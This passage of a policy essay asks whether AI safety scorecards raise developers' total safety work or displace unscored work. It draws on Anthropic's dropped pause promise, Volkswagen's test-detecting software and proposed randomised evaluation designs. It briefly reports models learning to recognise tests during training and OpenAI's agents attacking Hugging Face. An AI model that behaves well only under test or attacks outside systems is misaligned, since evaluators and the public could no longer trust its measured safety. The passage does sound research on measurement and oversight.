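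The institute's independence is also a strength because it doesn't need AI companies to look good, whereas the British government wanted hospitals to do well and rarely checked their figures. However, the institute has no power to inspect the companies.

### Where extra scored work comes from

A hospital under pressure mostly moves effort between services, as the eye clinic did when it saw new patients sooner but delayed follow-up appointments. An AI developer can move effort between areas of safety work, but it can also move effort to safety from building more capable models. Only the second kind of shift increases its total safety effort.

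Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, of whom 900 make its models more capable, 40 do scored safety work and 60 do unscored safety work. Because of a scorecard, it puts 20 more people on scored work. If they come from the capability teams, the number working on safety rises from 100 to 120, and the capability teams lose about 2% of their staff. If they come from unscored safety work, the number working on safety stays at 100, and unscored work loses a third of its staff. In the two-task model, g is the share of the new scored work that comes at the expense of unscored work, so g is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

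Taking the 20 researchers from capability work seems to sacrifice much less than taking them from other safety work, but the person who has to find them may not be able to do that. A head of safety can reassign her own staff quickly, but to get anyone else's, she has to persuade a colleague whose next model would then be late.

Competition makes that colleague harder to persuade. American mines seem to have become safer partly by producing less, but a mine that digs slightly less coal loses only the sales of that coal. A developer that releases a model three months late may lose customers to a rival with a better one, and with them the money to train its next model. g is likely to be closer to 1 when competition is fiercer. Hiring new safety staff avoids the problem only if executives will spend money on them that could have bought computing power.

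A public safety standard can draw a developer's effort away from product work. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives an inside account of this at Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky joined the company full-time in January 2025 and led the latest major rewrite of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework is Anthropic's own document, not a scorecard, but it creates similar pressure because falling short of a public standard is embarrassing. To stop people using Anthropic's models to make chemical and biological weapons, engineers had to build filters into its products and keep them running cheaply. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and make sure that partners selling the models used the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved such strong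 protection without something like the policy.

Karnofsky also describes something close to displacement. To protect its model weights, Anthropic concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. He thinks these limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company underinvested in the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against all sorts of attack. He also says safety-minded staff often do much of the work that such policies create, which can keep them from more important work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records an earlier change with a similar cause. In October 2024, the company relaxed a rule requiring comprehensive tests every three months because the rule had forced teams to prioritise frequent testing.

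Karnofsky wanted to change the old policy, so he had a reason to stress its drawbacks, and he gives no staffing figures. But he also blames himself for having emphasised the security of model weights. His account is among the most direct evidence that a public standard can lead an AI developer to put less effort into other safety work.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A promise to halt development is an unusually hard test of a developer's priorities, because the company can keep it only by giving up capability work, not by reassigning safety staff.

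The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic promised that if the safeguards were not ready in time, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). The company hoped the promise would make its staff finish the safeguards faster and encourage rivals to adopt similar policies. It also hoped to use the point when each level was reached to persuade other companies and governments to act.

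Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic later widened the exception so that it could also lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to admit the danger and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, conclude that all the old commitments were therefore conditional in principle.

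On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise. Version 3.0 of the policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company moved some of the more demanding safeguards, such as protecting model weights from theft by most governments, into the second group, but kept the safeguards it already had.

Anthropic will still delay a very capable model under either of two conditions. A model counts as very capable if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The first condition is that Anthropic has a clear lead, and the delay lasts only as long as the lead does. The second is that every competitor with a similar model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither condition holds if even one careless competitor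 is close behind.

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it stopped training AI models while others continued, it says, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, in an interview quoted by Futurism, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

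Anthropic had also found its own thresholds hard to apply. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they posed little risk, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such a trial ends.

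A single company may also be unable to put some of the highest-level safeguards in place on its own. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that stopping the most capable governments from stealing model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its highest levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

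The old policy could also have encouraged gaming. Williams and Freund explain that declaring a model dangerous would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. An outside grader who rewarded the promise would have given Anthropic more reason to keep it on paper, but declaring a model dangerous would still have had the same consequences.

In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months, it also publishes a report on the overall risk from its models and whether their benefits justify that risk. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that some of the work on these goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It had revised the policy three more times by 26 May.

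### What critics of the change argue

Many critics accept that the old promise was unworkable but still object to how Anthropic handled it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, writes in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company's hands. Another commenter says people made career decisions based on the promise. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. But he argues that people relied on the promise, and that breaking it makes any future agreement between AI companies harder to trust.

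Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what, or of who made important plans because of those promises. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it would pause alone. But he never saw a voluntary pause as a central aim of such policies, and expected them to work mainly by speeding up safeguards and giving regulators something to build on.

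The two sides also disagree about whether a pause by one company would help. Karnofsky expects a long period in which developers can neither show that their models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. He thinks a company that paused during that period would seem to be raising a false alarm. Williams and Freund think a pause would be a credible sign that Anthropic took the risk seriously, and could prompt governments or other companies to act. They think a report admitting to unacceptable risk would get much less attention if the company released the model anyway.

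Williams and Freund at first opposed the change but came to see it more favourably, mainly because of the new reports. They did not expect Anthropic to pause in any case, and think it is better to be honest about that than to make a promise it would not keep. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports. They also warned that rivals might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return.

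### What the weakened promises cost in grades

The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by adding conditions that depend on competitors. Not all of them were following Anthropic's example, since OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

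The institute's reviewers objected strongly, complaining of a "moving goalpost" and saying that the retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. But Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+, and it still had the best grade for its safety framework. If the reviewers had taken off another full letter in both Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety, the two domains where such a promise probably matters most, Anthropic would have scored 2.33 instead of 2.66, still a C+ and still in first place. A company deciding whether to risk falling behind its rivals therefore had very little to lose in the index by giving itself a way out of such a promise.

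The grades show only how small the penalty for the change was, and the reviewers may have been right not to make it larger. They may have given Anthropic credit for its new reports, and anyone who shares Karnofsky's view of pausing alone would say that an index should not reward a promise to do so.

As legal deadlines approached, all four companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks, which reviewers grade, but weakened the promise that could have set them back most. We would expect this if developers do scored work as long as it doesn't delay their models. Fear of liability under California's law could also explain it, but this is less convincing for Anthropic because the company uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties.

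### Carmakers and the laboratory test

Carmakers may be a better comparison than hospitals. They are private companies with strong rivals, and they design a product that somebody else tests.

In the European Union, carmakers measured each model's fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions in a standard laboratory test. Many countries based car taxes on the results, and a 2009 law limited the average emissions of each maker's new cars. The *From Laboratory to Road* reports, published by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, compared the official figures with fuel records from ordinary drivers and company fleets. New cars emitted about 8% more on the road than in the test in 2001, and 39% more in 2017. Official emissions fell by about 30% over that period, so emissions on the road fell by only about 10%.

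Much of this was legal. Makers could prepare a test car with well-inflated tyres and no optional equipment, and the rules allowed generous tolerances. Engineers also chose technology that suited the test. A system that switches the engine off when the car stops saves a lot of fuel in a test where the car stands still about a quarter of the time, but much less on a motorway. Drivers did get somewhat more efficient cars, but the official figures became a worse guide to fuel use as more money came to depend on them.

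In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars' pollution controls worked fully only during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had discovered the excess emissions by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment on board.

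An AI developer can tailor its product to a test more easily than a carmaker can. It can train a model on published test questions or similar ones, and Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies in their index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. A model may also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, as OpenAI's models did during training against covert actions, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect emissions tests. Volkswagen paid more than €30 billion in fines, repairs and compensation, but a developer that trained its model on a voluntary refusal test would probably break no law unless it misled people about the result.

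The comparison with vehicle emissions testing applies more to tests of models than to grades for companies, because a developer could build a model that behaves well only under test but couldn't do the same with a whistleblowing policy. The remedy also partly carries over. In 2017, European regulators introduced a more realistic laboratory test and began measuring some pollutants on the road. A scorecard publisher can similarly test a model through an ordinary customer account, using unpublished questions. This works for misuse, which testers can attempt themselves, but no one can run an equivalent real-world test of whether a model would escape human control.

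Graded AI companies are probably more like the Wisconsin hospitals than like carmakers or English hospitals, because the publisher of the Wisconsin report had no power over the hospitals.

### Staff, customers and calls for regulation

Scores are stronger than the table suggests, because some people with influence over AI developers want the developers to be safe. Safety researchers are scarce and can easily find work elsewhere. If some of them joined Anthropic because of its promise to pause, its reputation for safety helped it to recruit, just as a bad star rating made it harder for hospitals to hire. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's chair, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but staff who argue for safety would have good reason to use the survey in those discussions.

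These staff did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise, although some may have agreed with the decision. They may also have a financial interest in the company's growth. One commenter on Karnofsky's post was astonished that so few people had mentioned how rich Anthropic's leaders would become when it sold shares to the public.

Business customers can reward openness. In the 2025 transparency index, the four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, more than twice the average for those that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a company building a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks and so wants to know about its training data and safeguards. IBM, which came first, advertises its models on this basis. But Amazon, also in the business group, scored only 39, close to the other large developers, and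 one company refused to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a business supplier. Selling to businesses may therefore matter less than how much a developer has to hide from its closest rivals.

Government customers can push developers towards or away from safety. Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The Pentagon, a large customer, penalised the company for a limit that safety reviewers would probably want it to keep. Investors could gain more influence if developers sell shares to the public. SEC filings have drawn investors' attention to dangerous mines, and Anthropic has confidentially submitted a draft registration to the SEC.

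The companies also say they would accept rules that applied to everyone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced models, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. A rule that bound every developer would remove most of what rivals gain when one company slows down. Developers could then shift effort from capability work to safety work without putting any one company at a disadvantage.

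There are reasons to doubt how much the companies want a pause or regulation. The Future of Life Institute points out that their support for a pause depends on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. The proposals also leave open what would start a pause and who would decide when to end it. The institute advises OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their public policy positions match what they say about safety. Williams and Freund think that even Anthropic has pushed less hard for regulation than its own argument requires.

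The institute already grades how companies engage with proposed safety laws. Even a small reward might have some effect on that engagement, because a company gives up much less by supporting a rule that would bind every developer than by pausing alone.

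## How the effect on developers can be tested

People who disagree about scorecards could agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The table shows what each view predicts a company will do after a publisher starts scoring it, compared with a similar company that nobody scores.

| View | Scored work | Unscored work | Published documents | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
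| Scores increase safety work | Rises | Holds steady or rises | Describe the extra work | Scored work does not rise, or unscored work falls by as much |
| Scores draw effort away from unscored work | Rises | Falls | Describe the scored work more fully | Scored work rises and unscored work holds steady |
| Scores mainly change documents | Barely changes | Barely changes | Grow longer and match the indicators | Outsiders check the scored work and find much more of it |
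| Scores change nothing | No change | No change | No change | Any reliable difference |

Everyone except the sceptic in the last row expects fuller documents, so researchers can't distinguish between the other three views by reading documents alone. Measuring scored work would show whether anything besides the documents had changed. But those who expect more safety work in total and those who expect displacement disagree only about unscored work, which is the hardest to measure.

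The two sides should also agree on how much unscored work they would trade for scored work, such as how much server security they would give up for an extra round of outside testing. Otherwise both could claim the same result proved them right.

No published study appears to have used any of the designs below to measure how a safety scorecard affected AI developers. The retest of face recognition systems came closest.

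### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Checking whether companies improve after their first grade is an obvious but unreliable test, because companies with low scores tend to move back towards the average anyway. This may have happened with the KLD ratings. Suppose luck, such as a strict reviewer or a system card published the day after the deadline, accounts for half the variation in scores. A company 20 points below average would then be only about 10 points below average the next year, even if the scorecard had no effect on it.

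Scores on the transparency index have moved in roughly this way. Wan and colleagues report that, among the six companies that have appeared in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were at the top in 2023 and at the bottom in 2025, while AI21 Labs rose from 25 points to 66. Luck can't explain all of this, since some of these companies started or stopped publishing particular facts.

Low scorers don't always rise, though. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's scores fell by an average of 0.04 points for the top three companies and 0.24 for the five below them. Only Meta gained, from 1.10 to 1.32. DeepSeek and xAI each lost more than half a point, so any improvement in their luck was too small to prevent a decline.

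A publisher can partly allow for new indicators and companies by comparing only those that appear in both editions. The reviewers may still have become stricter, and the panel may have changed, as it did when Robert Trager joined the Future of Life Institute's reviewers for the July 2026 edition. To check for this, a publisher could mix some of the previous edition's evidence, without dates, into the new grading sheets and see whether reviewers give it the same grades. However, reviewers who know the field well would recognise some of it.

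Events are harder to allow for. In the three months after the July 2026 edition, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the EU gained its power to fine developers, and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it sets no penalties. Of the nine companies in the index, only the five American ones signed it, so researchers can't separate its effect from that of anything else that happened to American companies that autumn.

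Even a careful comparison of developers' practices before and after California's law took effect is hard to interpret. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and checked how clearly each company's own account of a revision identified the changes to its commitments. The accounts failed to clearly identify 60% of the important changes in three revisions made before the law took effect on 1 January 2026, and 67% in five revisions made afterwards.

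Zhu drew no conclusion about cause, and one good reason not to is that the two groups contain different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, while Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver appear only in the later group. The share of unclear changes rose from 56% to 67% at Anthropic and fell from 75% to 48% at Google DeepMind.

### Laws that start on different dates

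A comparison group, like the mines whose owners did not report to the SEC, helps with most of these problems. Suppose companies under a new law go from four groups of outside testers per model to seven, while companies outside the law go from two to four. The companies under the law gained three and the others gained two, so the difference-in-differences estimate of the law's effect is one extra group of testers per model. This estimate is right only if both sets of companies would have gained the same number without the law.

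*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) shows that the method can work with a limited number of companies. It studies Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected firms access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for software security flaws. The Glasswing firms' disclosures of flaws rose by about 120% relative to those of Chinese firms, or 36 extra flaws per firm each month. As a check, the researchers tested a false starting date a year earlier and found no effect. They had a clear starting date, monthly counts and a very large effect to detect.

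The duties for AI developers in the EU, California and New York also start on clear dates spread over about a year and a half, and Illinois has its own law. In principle, researchers could compare companies that already have a duty with those that don't yet.

In practice, the most important developers operate in many jurisdictions. OpenAI trains the same models for California and the EU, and the same engineers protect their weights from theft. If it improved its testing to satisfy the EU, it would have less left to improve when California's law began, and a study of that law would underestimate its effect. Chinese developers aren't an unaffected comparison group either, because the AI Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU.

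Legal duties that differ between states may still have the same effect on developers. New York's deadline for reporting a serious incident is much shorter than California's usual one, but a company that has already written a report for New York has little reason to delay sending it to California. New York's law might therefore speed up reporting to both states, and a comparison between them would not reveal that effect.

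Companies may respond to a law before it takes effect. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of earlier studies, finds that staff often use expected laws to win money and support for responsible AI work. Researchers who take their first measurements the month before a law takes effect may therefore miss much of its impact. They would do better to start measuring when the bill looks likely to pass.

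Small developers are much more numerous than large ones. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) covers explicit references to the EU's AI Act in a million discussions, 73 million edits and more than 4.2 million descriptive pages on Hugging Face. Edits have dates, so researchers could look for a jump in references when each legal duty began. But adding a reference to the law only changes a document, and hobbyists' behaviour is a poor guide to how OpenAI will behave.

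### Experiments that a publisher could run

Comparing laws that only require reports can't show what a grade does. A scorecard's publisher could find out by running its own experiments.

One option is to score indicators secretly before announcing them. The Future of Life Institute could draw up 20 new indicators, such as whether outside testers could try a version of the model without its safety filters, and score all nine companies on them from public evidence. It could then announce ten of them, chosen at random, and score all 20 again a year later. The secret scores would provide a baseline, which the face recognition study lacked for Amazon and Kairos. If the institute gave the full list to an outsider before the draw, it could later prove that it had dropped no inconvenient indicators.

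The companies wouldn't have to cooperate, so this is probably the easiest experiment to start. But it covers only work that outsiders can see, because once the institute asks a company about a secret indicator, the company can guess that the indicator matters.

The results would also be easy to misread, because a researcher who looked only at the gap between announced and secret indicators would prefer the scorecard that did less good. In the two-task model, the reward increased scored work by 0.53 whether the tasks competed or helped each other. When they competed, unscored work fell by 0.27, so the gap between scored and unscored work widened by 0.80 while total safety work rose by only 0.27. When they helped each other, unscored work rose by 0.27, so the gap widened by 0.27 and the total rose by 0.80. The researcher therefore has to find out whether the work behind the secret indicators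 rose or fell, which requires a few companies outside the scorecard for comparison, or several rounds of secret scores before the announcement.

A publisher can also rotate indicators that companies already know about. It might score bug bounties in one edition and leave them out of the next, and tell companies each time. If companies expanded their bounties while they were scored and cut them afterwards, the score was probably the reason. Nursing homes' improvements similarly disappeared after inspections. If companies kept their bounties, they might have come to value them, or they might just not have closed them yet.

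This test only works if companies know what will count, which rotation as a remedy for displacement does not require. Companies also need time to respond. The institute published its four editions over about 20 months, so the gaps between them may be too short for a company to hire a team and show results.

Giving some companies public grades and others private ones would separate the effect on reputation from the effect of the information in the grades, as in the Wisconsin hospital study. An AI scorecard's publisher could improve on that study by choosing the public group at random. OpenAI and its main rivals have had public grades since 2024, so the best candidates are developers that no scorecard covers yet. A publisher could grade 20 of them, publish the grades of ten chosen at random, and send the other ten their grades privately. If both groups improved equally, making the grades public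 would have had no additional effect.

Customers could reasonably object if a publisher knew a developer was careless and did not tell them. Publishing the private grades after a year would partly answer this objection, but it would limit the test to that year. Private grades might also leak, and companies with good grades would have a strong incentive to leak them.

These experiments can't measure work that leaves no public trace, such as server security, so somebody has to check it inside the company. An auditor could arrive unannounced, pick a topic at random, and ask for the records of a week several months earlier, when nobody could have prepared for the visit. To test a scorecard's effect, the auditor would need to do this before and after the scorecard changed, for instance before and after the institute announced its ten new indicators.

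The auditor would have to keep the findings out of the grade, or the audited work would become scored work. Companies might also take better care of all their unscored work once they knew an auditor could inspect it. That would be good for safety, but it would hide the displacement the auditor was looking for.

Some outsiders may soon have the necessary access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to place independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The company would know the evaluators were there, but they could still choose a topic it didn't expect.

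### Measuring the work that nobody scores

| Measure | Who holds the data | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff on each safety task | The company | Give product engineers safety job titles |
| Computing power for each safety task | The company, with cloud providers seeing part of it | Label capability research as safety research |
| Time to fix reported faults | The company and whoever reported the fault | Mark faults as fixed when they aren't, or leave the hard ones open |
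| Research output | Anyone, if the work is public | Split one study into several papers |

The Future of Life Institute's survey already asks companies roughly how many full-time technical staff each of their safety teams has. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team working on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but did not say how big they were.

Under the survey's instructions, companies count each person once, in their main team. This prevents double counting but hides when people are diverted from their usual work. A security engineer who spends all spring helping outside testers still counts as a security engineer. Asking a random sample of staff what they worked on last week would reveal more, if managers didn't see the answers.

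Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that, according to figures Anthropic published, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so it considers these figures conservative.

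A single figure for all safety work can't show whether a developer has shifted effort from one safety task to another. If Anthropic moved half its safety computing from research on test awareness to refusal training, the total would still be 6%. An outside researcher would need the share for each task, ideally over many weeks, because a single week might fall just before a launch.

The definition of safety work also matters. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* describes the same 6% to 12% as the share of Anthropic's computing resources devoted to safety monitoring, which is only one kind of safety work. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20% extra computing power (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that applied to everything a company did, monitoring would use a sixth of its total computing power. A developer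 could appear to triple its safety work by counting monitoring that it had previously left out.

Promises about computing power can be just as hard to assess. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. If a company's computing power doubled after such a pledge, it could keep the pledge with 10% of the new total. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that outsiders can detect and count computing power, and that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, partly because good safety research can also make models more capable.

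Detailed records of computing jobs would help test whether scorecards change what developers prioritise. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log each job with details such as which chips it used and for how long, so that auditors can check what the job was for. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version would not be reliable enough if companies were under strong pressure to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

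Dean and Larsen want to verify a slowdown in AI development. In their example, the share of computing power used for capability research falls from 66% to 20%, so an error of 6% would hardly matter. But if that means 6% of all a company's computing power, the error is larger than the share Anthropic reported for all safety research in its sample week. A company might then close every safety project without the change showing in its logs. Auditors with the access that Brundage and colleagues want could check the logs against interviews. A project logged as safety research would be suspect if nobody on the safety teams had heard of it.

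The time a company takes to fix a fault is harder to fake when an outsider reported it, because that person can try the same attack again. Averaging only the faults a company has fixed can be misleading, because it leaves out those still open. A company that fixed nine faults in two days each and ignored the tenth for a year would have an average of two days. The share of faults still open after 30 days would be more informative, as long as the faults were about equally serious. When a company finds faults itself, researchers depend on what it chooses to report, so a company that reports more incidents than its rivals might just be more honest. OpenAI disclosed six incidents of concerning model behaviour in September 2026 and set up a process for reporting future ones, but according to Scripps News no industry-wide standard exists.

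Research output is the easiest of the four to collect but probably the least useful, because published safety research is itself scored work.

### What nine companies can show

Suppose a publisher could choose four of nine developers at random and score only those. There are 126 possible choices. If scoring has no effect, each developer would have acted the same whether or not it was chosen. A researcher can therefore calculate what the difference between scored and unscored developers would have been under each choice. The share of choices that give a difference at least as large as the observed one is the *p-value*. This method is called a permutation test.

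The smallest possible p-value is 1 in 126, or about 0.008, which occurs only if all four scored companies improve more than all five others. Pairing each scored company with each of the others makes 20 pairs. In a test that uses only the companies' ranks, the p-value stays below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the scored company improves less in at most two of those pairs. Two such pairs give a p-value of 0.032, and three give 0.056.

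If three of six companies are chosen at random to be scored, there are only 20 ways to choose them, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. Suppose the scored companies improve by 5, 4 and 3 points and the others by 2, 1 and 0. No other choice of three companies would give such a large difference between the groups, so the p-value is 0.05. If the scored companies had instead improved by 5, 4 and 2 points and the others by 3, 1 and 0, one other choice would give a larger difference, and the p-value would be 0.10. These are one-sided tests, which can detect only improvement. With six companies, a two-sided test, which can also detect harm, could not give a p-value below 0.10, however large the effect.

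A modest effect would be easy to miss. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's scores for eight companies changed by between −0.55 and +0.22, with a standard deviation of about 0.26. If researchers' measure of safety work varied as much, an ordinary statistical test would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the four scored companies gained about half a point more than the other five. Half a point is more than the difference between a C and a C+. A study that found no significant effect would therefore be weak evidence that scorecards only change documents.

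Zhu's study includes the closest thing to such a test on AI developers. Companies described three of their framework revisions in prose and five in itemised lists. The prose accounts left 70% of the important changes unclear and the lists 61%, with a p-value of 0.13 based on the 56 possible ways to assign the formats to the revisions. At Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the two companies that used both formats, the prose account left more unclear. But companies chose the format themselves, so even a tiny p-value would not have shown that lists make them more open. The study also did not look at the effect of a scorecard.

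### What repeated rounds and more indicators add

If the publisher made a new draw of four companies for a second edition, there would be 126 × 126, or 15,876, possible pairs of draws. Even with six companies there would be 400, and the smallest possible p-value would fall from 0.05 to 0.0025. Some companies would also be scored in one round and unscored in the other, so researchers could compare each with itself. That comparison works poorly for lasting changes, because a company that built a secure testing system while it was scored would still have it if it went unscored in the next round, which would make the unscored group look better than it should.

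Keeping the same four companies in the scored group avoids that problem, and repeated measurements would average out some of the chance variation. But there would still be 126 possible ways to draw the four companies, however many editions the publisher produces.

Adding indicators helps less than it might seem to, because one decision can change many of a company's scores at once. Nine companies with 37 indicators each therefore provide fewer than 333 independent observations. A new head of safety might strengthen testing, internal monitoring and the safety framework in the same year, and a lawyer who opposes disclosure could lower every score that depends on publication. When xAI stopped answering the institute's survey, there was less evidence for several of its scores.

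A simple formula shows how much this matters. If any two indicators within a company have a correlation of ρ, then m indicators tell a researcher as much about that company's average as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones would. With ρ at 0.5, 37 indicators are worth about 1.95 independent ones, and doubling the number to 74 raises this only to 1.97. With ρ at 0.1, the 37 are worth about eight. The Glasswing researchers dealt with the same problem by also estimating the effect separately for each firm and testing the average of those estimates. A firm that disclosed hundreds of flaws then counted once, as did a firm that disclosed a few.

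Developers aren't fully independent of each other. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed very similar things, with OpenAI earning only two points that Anthropic did not, and that Amazon and Google also resembled each other. If an unscored company copies a practice from a scored rival, the difference between scored and unscored companies shrinks, and the scorecard's effect looks smaller than it is.

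Drawing indicators at random instead of companies allows many more possible draws. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten indicators out of 20. But if scores on indicators about the same subject change together, as they probably would for three about whistleblowing, the publisher should draw those indicators as a group. The institute's index has six domains, and choosing three of them gives 20 possible draws, the same number as choosing three of six companies.

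A publisher could try a design on simulated companies before using it on real ones. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market for AI models in which a regulator can order audits or make companies publish safety reports. Researchers could build a known amount of displacement into a simulation like this and see how often a design would detect it with nine companies. They would still have to guess how real developers behave.

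Researchers would also need to register their main measure before they draw the companies or the indicators. If scoring had no effect and they tested each of 37 indicators separately at the 5% level, they should expect about two to look significant by chance. A publisher that wanted good news about its scorecard could report only those.
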